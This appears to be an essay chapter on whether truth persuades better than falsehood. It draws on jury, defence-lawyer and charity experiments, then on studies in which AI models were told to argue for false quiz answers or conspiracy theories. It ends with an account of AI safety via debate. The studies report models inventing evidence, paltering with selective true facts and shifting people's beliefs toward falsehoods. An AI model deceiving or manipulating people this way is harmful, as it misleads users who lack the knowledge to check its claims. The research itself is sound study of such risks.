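In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went before juries. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study with about 300 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The questionnaire asked the trial judges to record their own verdicts before they heard the jury's. The figures from both studies count half of all hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

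| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14% | 13% |
| Judge for conviction, jury for acquittal | 19% | 19% |
| Judge for acquittal, jury for conviction | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the older trials and 75% of the newer ones. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because both convict most defendants. If they had convicted at their actual rates but chosen whom to convict at random, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time.

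If each case has one right verdict, at least one of the two must be wrong whenever a judge and jury disagree. They disagreed in 22% to 25% of trials, so the average error rate of judges and juries must be at least 11% to 12.5%. It could be much higher, since both may have been wrong in many of the trials where they agreed.

The newer study gives some support to the idea that the side with better material tends to win. Judges rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. Juries convicted in 98 of the 113 trials where the judge rated it strong (6 or 7), 91 of the 149 where the judge rated it medium, and 12 of the 26 where the judge rated it weak (1 or 2). So juries seem to respond to something in the case that judges also notice. But judges could rate only the evidence that the lawyers presented, so the ratings partly reflect the lawyers' work. The ratings also seem rather rough,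 because judges would have convicted in seven of the trials where they rated the evidence weak.

Most of the disagreement came from juries acquitting defendants whom the judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries require stronger evidence than judges do, and they find little sign that complicated evidence or law confused jurors. Kalven and Zeisel thought the disagreement also arose because jurors feel free to act on values outside the law when the evidence is close. Farrell and Givelber (2010) discuss this explanation in *Liberation Reconsidered*.

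If they were right, the judge's opinion is a poor standard for assessing a jury's verdict when law and justice conflict. In Washington, for example, judge and jury agreed in only four of 12 weapons cases, though 12 is a very small sample. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that jurors may react against mandatory sentences they consider unfair. A jury that acquitted for this reason would be doing roughly what Aristotle wanted for the man with the ring, but a researcher who treated the judge's verdict as correct would count the acquittal as a mistake.

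### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Lawyers and clients usually choose each other, so a lawyer who wins often may just have easier cases. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) avoids this problem by studying murder cases in Philadelphia. From April 1993, a clerk there assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit with salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Because the clerk followed the order of a log book, both groups should have had about the same share of guilty people. The study covers 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

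Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators to help them. An appointed lawyer received a flat fee of $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial and up to $400 for each day in court.

Many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. By formal arraignment, only 59% of those the clerk had assigned to public defenders still had one, while 16% of the others had acquired one. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore understate the effect of having a public defender. Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the clerk had assigned them, then scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For life sentences, the difference was 6.7 percentage points. Dividing that by the 44-point difference in the share of defendants who had a public defender gives about 15 points, and adjusting for defendant and case characteristics makes it 16.

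| Outcome | Group assigned appointed lawyers | Group assigned public defenders | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | 4 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | 2.6 years shorter |
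| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The murder conviction result is the least certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about 22 percentage points. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, it is no longer significant, but the results for life sentences and time in prison remain significant. Death sentences were too rare for the study to detect an effect.

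Some of the benefit probably came from outside the courtroom. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often, perhaps to lesser charges, which would have spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. Anderson and Heaton also interviewed judges and lawyers, who described institutional reasons why appointed lawyers prepared less thoroughly. The study therefore measures a broader skill than Aristotle's rhetoric, one that includes investigating a case and advising a client.

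Philadelphia may also be an extreme case. Public defenders there reduced average sentences by about 31%. In an earlier study that also used random assignment, Radha Iyengar found that public defenders in the federal courts reduced sentences by 16% compared with appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the difference may arise because lawyers matter more in murder cases, or because of how the city paid its appointed lawyers.

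### Whose fault is a wrong verdict?

The Philadelphia results partly support Aristotle's view that when the just side loses, its own advocates are to blame, because they show that advocates can lose cases that better advocates would have won. If the estimate is right, at least 16 in every 100 defendants would have received a life sentence with one kind of lawyer but not with the other.

The same figure shows that a just case does not win by itself, whichever group got the fairer results. Perhaps the appointed lawyers' clients received sentences they didn't deserve, in which case the just side lost because of its own advocates, as Aristotle says. Or perhaps the public defenders helped guilty people escape the sentences they deserved. The just side would then have lost because its opponents were skilled, even if the prosecutors worked as hard as in every other case. We can't distinguish these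 possibilities using random assignment. In terms of the earlier model, the study is evidence that skill matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the size of the truth advantage.

A lawyer who loses a case because he prepared poorly may not deserve all the blame. Philadelphia paid appointed lawyers the same whether they prepared a case well or badly, and did not limit how many cases they accepted. Aristotle wants better-trained advocates, whereas Anderson and Heaton suggest learning from fields such as medicine, which have tried to make results depend less on the skill of individual professionals.

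Aristotle's inference also leaves out the judge or jury. In about a quarter of trials, the judge and jury disagreed after hearing the same lawyers, so the result depended on who was deciding. If the jury was wrong in one of those trials, the losing advocate had still said enough to convince the judge. Aristotle could reply that the advocate should have adapted his case to the jury. That is fair if the jurors misunderstood an argument he could have made more clearly, but much less fair if they disliked his client or surrendered to the other side, as Aristotle says Athenian jurors did.

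Kalven and Zeisel thought that differences between the two sides' lawyers were only a minor cause of disagreement between judges and juries. This doesn't conflict with the findings from Philadelphia. When a lawyer wins over both judge and jury, the two agree, so most of the lawyer's influence wouldn't show up in a study of disagreements.

These studies provide better evidence that tribunals differ than that they are biased. In the newer trials, juries that acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted were on average 37% African American, compared with 20% to 23% for the other juries. But when Eisenberg and colleagues accounted for the strength of the evidence and other factors, they found little support for the common belief that juries with more African-American members convict less often. Judges and juries agreed in 89% of the Phoenix trials and 64% of the Washington trials, though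 the two courts may have tried different kinds of cases.

### Arguments for giving to charity

Trials are mostly about what one person did. With various colleagues, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has tested whether arguments can change how people act on more general moral questions.

Early attempts by Schwitzgebel, McVey and May to increase charitable giving with a philosophical argument failed. Their *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022) reports four experiments in which participants read such an argument, a story about a child helped by donations, both, or an unrelated text. In one that measured actual donations, the story appeared to increase giving, but the argument appeared to have no effect, either alone or with the story.

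In 2020 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find an argument that would persuade people to donate to charity. They received 90 entries, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. The rules excluded stories, real people and vivid descriptions. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, pointed out that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind, and asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight.

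In the first of two follow-up studies in the preprint *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, with 2,161 participants, people who read one of five promising entries gave away about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than people who read a control text. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* that an argument did about as well as an emotional appeal with a picture of a child. The argument may have worked partly through emotion, since people who were more upset gave more, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020).

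The second follow-up study tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people. Arguments were more effective if they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sacrifice could do a lot of good. The last two are good reasons to donate by most standards, but mentioning children may just be more moving.

*What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (Schwitzgebel, 2024), a simpler analysis of the same data, found that people gave $3.29 on average after arguments that answered objections and $3.45 after arguments that did not. Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis, by contrast, had found a small advantage for messages that refute the other side. Perhaps the charity arguments raised objections that readers wouldn't have thought of. But the 16-cent difference was barely significant, and entrants had combined features however they liked, so the effect of any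 one feature is hard to isolate. For instance, appeals to equality did best in the simple analysis, but the preprint lists the equivalence of persons among the less predictive features.

These experiments show that reasons can move people to act, and that some reasons work better than others. They also suggest that skill matters, because professional philosophers failed several times before a contest produced arguments that worked. But all 90 entries argued for giving, and nobody wrote an equally careful case for keeping the money, so the experiments can't show that the better side has an advantage.

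### Arguments about eating meat

The studies on meat offer a rough standard for judging which side is right. According to UC Riverside (2020), the researchers chose factory farming partly because philosophers widely agree that it would be better if the average North American ate less factory-farmed meat. In Aristotle's terms, this is an opinion of the wise. The researchers also chose the topic because people change their minds about it more easily than about other topics, so the results may not apply to firmer convictions.

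For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. According to anonymised campus dining receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25% among the students who had studied meat ethics.

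The researchers then ran a second study with 730 students, which they describe in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. All the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Schwitzgebel reported in *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021) that students again ate less meat.

These studies are unusual in using receipts. Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* says the other evidence on whether ethics classes change behaviour is weak in either direction, because it comes from contrived laboratory tests or self-reports. But the students who studied meat did not hear an equally skilled defence of factory farming. If students heard one and still ate less meat, that would be evidence for Aristotle's claim about justice only if the philosophers are right about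 meat.

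## Are AI systems more persuasive when they argue for the truth?

In the charity and meat experiments, nobody made an equally careful case for the other side. AI chatbots make this easier, because a researcher can have the same model argue for a true claim with one person and a false claim with another, giving both claims a speaker of the same general ability. But the chatbot has no opponent in these experiments, so only the listener can raise objections. The results are therefore relevant to the equal-skill version of Aristotle's claim but don't quite test it.

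### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude or another participant, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

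| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% (7.8 points higher) | 62.4% (7.8 points lower) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (12.2 points higher) | 55.1% (15.1 points lower) |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 82% of the time when that answer was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Most of that gap existed before Claude wrote anything, since people who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Compared with that baseline, human persuaders moved people equally far towards right and wrong answers, and Claude moved them slightly further towards wrong ones.

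But percentage points may be the wrong measure, because with 70% of answers already correct, a truthful persuader could add at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could remove 70. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the mistakes people would otherwise have made and turned about 22% of their correct answers into wrong ones, which makes truth seem more persuasive. On the log-odds scale used earlier for two opposing speakers, however, the shifts are nearly equal, at 0.69 towards the truth and 0.65 away from it. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show whether truth has an advantage. Liu and colleagues recommend that later studies use harder questions, with a starting accuracy closer to 50%.

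Their follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced questions about future events with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone were right 75.3% of the time. DeepSeek raised this to 83.6% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong ones. This time the shift towards falsehood was larger than the shift towards truth even in log-odds (0.80 against 0.51).

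Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question as the quiz went on, while compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. The same pattern appeared with DeepSeek but not with human persuaders. People also seemed to trust the AI less after it tried and failed to deceive them. If Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right one, later compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that listeners can become warier of a persuader who is often wrong.

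Claude seems to have been more persuasive than the human persuaders partly because of its style. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with their 14, and used more emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally". Statistically, those emphatic words accounted for part of its lead. A speaker can sound certain about either side, so this skill does not favour the truth.

### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

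Quiz takers start with opinions that are mostly right, which complicates the comparison. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues avoided this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) by recruiting undecided people. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. Each participant then had a short text conversation with an AI told to argue for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side, except in Study 3.

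Conspiracy theories can be true, but an automated fact-check rated 91% of these false and 2% true, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always on the side of the truth.

| Study | AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points up | 12.1 points down |
| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points up | 12.9 points down |
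| 3 | Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points up | 11.0 points down |

In Studies 1 and 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about equally far whether it argued for or against the truth. The confidence intervals exclude a large truth advantage in average belief, allowing at most about 1 point in Study 1 and about 3.6 points in Study 2.

The ordinary model's safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. One participant in Study 2 suspected that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour and put the chance at 49%. After a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant put it at 99%.

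Arguing for the truth more often produced large changes in belief, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced small increases. Costello and colleagues conclude that it convinced many people that the theory might have some merit, while arguing against it persuaded fewer people, but those people abandoned the theory more completely. They did not plan this comparison in advance, but they found the same pattern in Study 4. How much it matters depends on the decision. A small change is enough to tip an evenly divided juror, but it might take a large one to make somebody give up a belief for good.

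Participants also seemed to like the misleading AI better. In Study 1 they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and found it more informative and collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. One sentence in the paper, about all four studies together, gives the higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theories, but this is probably a slip. It contradicts the abstract, the detailed results of the first two studies and the discussion. The pooled difference in trust, 0.09 standard deviations, is also the same size as in each of those two studies, where it favoured the misleading AI. The direction of this difference matters because people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade either way.

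After the misleading conversations, participants had a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and the participant who had reached 99% on aircraft trails dropped to 10%. The result is encouraging, but participants first read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information. Litigants in Athens could accuse an opponent of lying, but they couldn't count on the court to give a similar warning.

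### Accurate claims and paltering

In Study 3, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Under this rule, it was clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Its effect when arguing against the theories was 11.0 points, not significantly different from before, while its effect when arguing for them fell to 4.6 points.

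Part of the change came from the AI not really trying to support the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the AI often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the remaining conversations, belief must have risen by about 8 points, compared with 12 in Study 2. By this rough calculation, weaker persuasion accounts for slightly more than half of the change, and the failures to argue for the theory account for the rest.

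A fairer comparison leaves out the conversations in which the AI did not, or would not, support the theory. With those excluded, the truth still had an advantage of about 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 6.12. Costello and colleagues did not preregister Study 3 separately, and they label its results exploratory. The evidence that accurate arguments for the truth are more persuasive than accurate arguments for falsehood is therefore fairly weak, although the evidence that the instruction reduced the harm is strong.

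In the fact-checks for Study 2, 22.8% of GPT-4o's supporting claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it argued against one, although it was free to invent evidence for either side. In Study 1 the figures were 26.5% and 11.8%. Apparently the model could find enough true material for the true side and had to make up more for the false side, which fits the materials version of Aristotle's claim. But the invented evidence persuaded listeners just as much, probably because they couldn't check it during the conversation. When the researchers banned invention, the side with better materials became the more persuasive one.

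Even then, the AI could make false theories more believable. In all three studies, most of what it said in support of them was accurate. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A palterer picks out suggestive facts, leaves out the context, or puts two truths side by side so that the listener draws a false conclusion. An example is the speaker who cited Helen's hospital visits to praise her compassion, knowing that she had gone there to collect a debt.

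A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will find nothing wrong with such a speech, though an opponent who knew why Helen was at the hospital could answer it in a sentence. An instruction to be accurate removes the false premises from a bad argument, but it doesn't expose what the speaker has left out. That usually requires someone who knows the missing fact.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that methods that made AI models more persuasive about political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't show that falsehoods are more convincing, because a model pushed to make many factual claims may simply make more false ones. Study 3 suggests that a speaker arguing for the truth loses little persuasiveness by avoiding false claims.

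The side arguing against a conspiracy theory may not need many facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. A conversation with an AI reduced participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories about the event by about 7 points, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories, and more on questions and reminders of how little anyone knew. No AI argued for the theories, so the experiment can't show which side would have gained more from the shortage of facts.

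### Four newer models and what people would share

Study 4 repeated the comparison with four newer models, keeping their ordinary safeguards but again giving them permission to invent evidence.

| Model and developer | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief when told to argue against | How often it tried to argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it |
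|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 23.2 points up | 17.1 points down | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 20.9 points up | 18.5 points down | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16.1 points up | 25.3 points down | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 14.0 points *down* | Not given here | 21% | 3.6% |

The first three models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, and neither side was consistently more persuasive. Gemini was more effective when arguing against the theories, and Claude was more effective when arguing for them. Claude raised belief the most even though it made the fewest false claims of the three, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

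When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to support a theory, however, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people believed the theory less afterwards whichever instruction the model had received. This gives truth an advantage that Aristotle did not consider, because it comes from the speaker and not from the facts. The experiment gives no reason to think that people would have resisted the model if it had obeyed. The other three models did not behave this way, so developers do not get this result automatically.

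In Study 4, the asymmetry was much clearer in what people were willing to share. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion who would probably publish a supportive post rose by less than 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and by 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant. Among conversations in which the models did as instructed, arguing against a theory shifted posts roughly three times as much as arguing for it.

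Changes in belief can't explain this, because belief moved about as far in both directions. The asymmetry was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved toward the AI's position at all. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation.

On Twitter, by contrast, false stories reached more people than true ones. The two findings may be compatible, because writing a post about a theory you half believe takes more thought than sharing a surprising story. The posts in Study 4 were also imaginary, and people may be more careful in a survey than online.

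### When the listener is already confident

Most people in these conspiracy studies had little reason to prefer one side. Other experiments suggest that the truth is more persuasive when listeners already hold a confident opinion.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. In one, a person in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water. Does the water level go up or down? It goes down, because a rock in a canoe displaces its own weight of water, while a rock on the bottom displaces only its own volume. In a trial of the questions, 19% of students got this one right.

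Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Advisers differed in how often they had been right on earlier questions, and some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation while others did not. The first three experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-4.5 as the adviser and had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all students. The fourth used GPT-5 and human advisers and had 386 participants, recruited online.

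The main test in the first two experiments used the questions people were least confident about, and the truth had no advantage. In Experiment 1, for example, GPT-4.5 persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Jones and colleagues then combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier record was unrelated to whether it was now telling the truth. The AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The gap was about 1 percentage point when participants started out 50% confident and about 17 points when they started out 90% confident.

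Almost all of this came from people who started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that the AI could talk them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who started out wrong, the chance that it could talk them into the right answer fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence therefore seems to have protected true beliefs more than false ones, perhaps because people who were confidently right more often had a reason that held up in the conversation. Someone with a confident but wrong intuition about a canoe, for example, has little to say in its defense once the physics is explained.

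This advantage is real, but it applies in a limited range of cases. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they don't know, where the advantage was close to zero.

On the last question in Experiment 3, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer after the participant had given the right one. Participants' average confidence in their right answers was 95%, but the adviser persuaded 42% of the people who talked to it. In the earlier puzzle experiments with printed arguments, almost nobody gave up a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. But those arguments came from people who had made an honest mistake, while GPT-4.5 could look for the most convincing mistake and then answer objections to it.

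### Bare hints and broken arguments

Instead of a conversation, some participants in Experiment 3 received only a hint, a message saying that one of the answers was correct, with no reasons. Among people who never learned the correct answers, hints succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. If true answers were more believable just because they sounded right, the true hints should have done better. Conversations succeeded 81% of the time when the AI argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood.

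So the truth's advantage seems to depend on advisers having room to argue, which fits Aristotle's view that true conclusions are easier to reach by reasoning. But the advisers who told the truth in these trials had done so every time, so participants may have been responding partly to their experience of the adviser. On the first question, before they had any such experience, the gap in Experiment 3's conversations was only 65% to 59%, too small to distinguish from chance. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first questions from Experiments 1 and 2, the gap was larger and statistically significant, at 84% to 57%.

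The AI conceded that the participant was right or that its own answer was wrong in 8.0% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend a true one. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and so reaches half of its tenth-day size on day nine. The researchers told some AI advisers to argue for day five, and those advisers conceded 54% of the time. It is hard to explain daily doubling at length without showing that the starter was half its final size the day before.

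These concessions can count either for or against a truth advantage. If the advantage is supposed to come from how listeners respond to the truth, the concessions inflate it. Without them, the pooled difference between true and false answers falls just short of significance (p = 0.053). But when an advocate gives up because his argument has failed, that is good evidence that the false side has weaker material to argue from. Some concessions may also have happened because a well-informed participant pressed the AI hard, so excluding them would remove some of the cases where the truth was argued best. The relation between confidence and the truth advantage was slightly stronger without the concessions.

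Paltering was rare when advisers were free to lie. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations with human and AI advisers contained misleading statements but no false ones. Speakers may need paltering mainly when they are forbidden to lie, as in Costello and colleagues' Study 3. It is also difficult to measure, since the people who coded the conversations agreed less about misleading statements than about any other feature.

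### AI and human persuaders

Experiment 4 randomly assigned human advisers to argue for true or false answers, so neither side had better advocates on average. This makes it one of the more direct tests of the equal-skill version of Aristotle's claim for human speakers, although again only the listener argued the other side.

| Adviser on the last question | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer | Difference |
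|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

People were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. GPT-5 was also more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The human and GPT-5 advantages did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.27), and the experiment was too small to determine whether the AI's advantage is really smaller.

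One comparison in the table does not depend on that question. GPT-5 was about as successful with falsehoods as human advisers were with the truth. They spoke in separate conversations rather than against each other, but the comparison illustrates how much the speaker's skill can matter. If a dishonest litigant had GPT-5's help and an honest one did not, the honest one might lose despite the truth advantage.

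The human result may partly reflect the difficulty of lying. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a wrong answer that they had rejected at the start. But discomfort with arguing against one's own opinion can't be the full explanation, because people who had first got a question wrong argued for the right answer at least as successfully as people who had got it right. Perhaps having to find arguments for the other answer showed some of them that it was correct, which is one of the benefits Aristotle expected from arguing both sides.

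The human advocates of true answers also made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 when it argued for the true answer. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". It isn't clear whether these statements were mistaken or made up, but an advocate who defends a true conclusion with an obvious falsehood fits Aristotle's idea of a side that loses through its own fault.

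The human persuaders in these experiments were ordinary participants recruited online, not chosen for their skill at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results are evidence about persuasive skill, not about whether truth is more persuasive, because political questions and requests for money usually have no agreed right answer. They do suggest that lack of practice doesn't fully explain the human advisers' weakness in the other experiments.

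### Why the results differ

The listener's starting confidence explains much of the disagreement between Costello and colleagues and Jones and colleagues, although they measured it differently. Costello's scale runs from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), so 50 means complete uncertainty. On Jones's scale, 0% confidence means complete uncertainty about which of two answers is right, so a belief of 25 or 75 on Costello's scale corresponds to about 50% confidence. Costello and colleagues included only people whose beliefs fell between 25 and 75, so nearly all of their participants belonged to the group in which Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage.

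The subject matter probably contributed too. People can work through the sourdough question with a pencil, so they may catch a false argument about it, but they can't examine the archives during a chat about an assassination. Liu and colleagues' trivia questions are closer to the assassination case, since people can't usually recover a forgotten fact by reasoning.

The evidence is less clear on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Liu's quiz takers became warier of an AI that argued for wrong answers. In Jones's Experiment 3, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation became much more selective about whom they followed. On the last question, they followed advisers 67% of the time if those advisers had always been right and 21% of the time if they had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.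 Liu's quiz takers may have watched their partner more closely because they were paid for correct answers, while Jones's participants were not. They also had ten questions, rather than five, in which to notice a problem.

All the AI results also call for caution because a model arguing for the truth is usually arguing for the answer it would have given anyway. Jones and colleagues point out that models might argue better for whatever their training has led them to favour, whether or not it is true. To separate the effect of truth from the effect of training, researchers would need questions that the model itself gets wrong. The study's human advisers offer some reassurance, since they argued for true answers just as well when they had not initially believed them.

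All of the AI models in these three sets of experiments have successors that the experiments did not test. Greater skill could help an AI explain a true answer or disguise a false one, and it also matters whether the AI obeys instructions to defend a false answer. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false answer it could not defend, but GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, though its instructions and subject were different. If later models defend whatever they are told to defend, the people talking to them will have to find the faults in their arguments, and in these experiments those people often had much less knowledge to draw on than the AI did.

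## How does AI debate rely on a truth advantage?

Developers often train an AI system by asking people to rate its answers. When the answers are too complicated for the raters to judge, the system may learn to give answers that only look good. People who know less than the system have trouble finding the faults in its arguments, but a second AI system might find them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle.

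In AI debate, two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. Afterwards, developers can use a system's answers without holding debates, because it should have learned to give answers that would hold up in one.

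Neither system has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead to an equilibrium, where neither system could win more often by changing only its own strategy. They hope both systems will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

This hope depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

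"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the truth advantage with a game in which two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims that it shows a dog playing in grass, and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot. Bob now has to invent another lie that fits the rest of the photograph, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Once they disagree about a single pixel, she can show that pixel to the judge.

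Aristotle says something similar when he calls true things easier to prove. In both cases, the advantage depends on the liar facing an able opponent. Aristotle blames the advocates when the truth loses, and Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Their remedy, which wasn't available to Athenian litigants, is to make both debaters copies of the same model. AI debate therefore only needs Aristotle's claim to hold when the debaters are equally skilled.

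Aristotle says truth has the advantage because it is naturally stronger and people have a sufficient instinct for it. Irving and colleagues are less confident about people, who tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and rely more on rules and training. Under one of their rules, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw, however many other points the opponent has made. A litigant facing ten false accusations would then need to disprove only one.

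The same rule could reward the spurious refutations Aristotle complained about, in which a defendant answers a probable claim by pointing out that it isn't certain. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated their confidence in it.

### Dividing a claim until the judge can check it

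A small version of an example from Irving and colleagues shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add, but only has time to test whether one number is prime.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be two.
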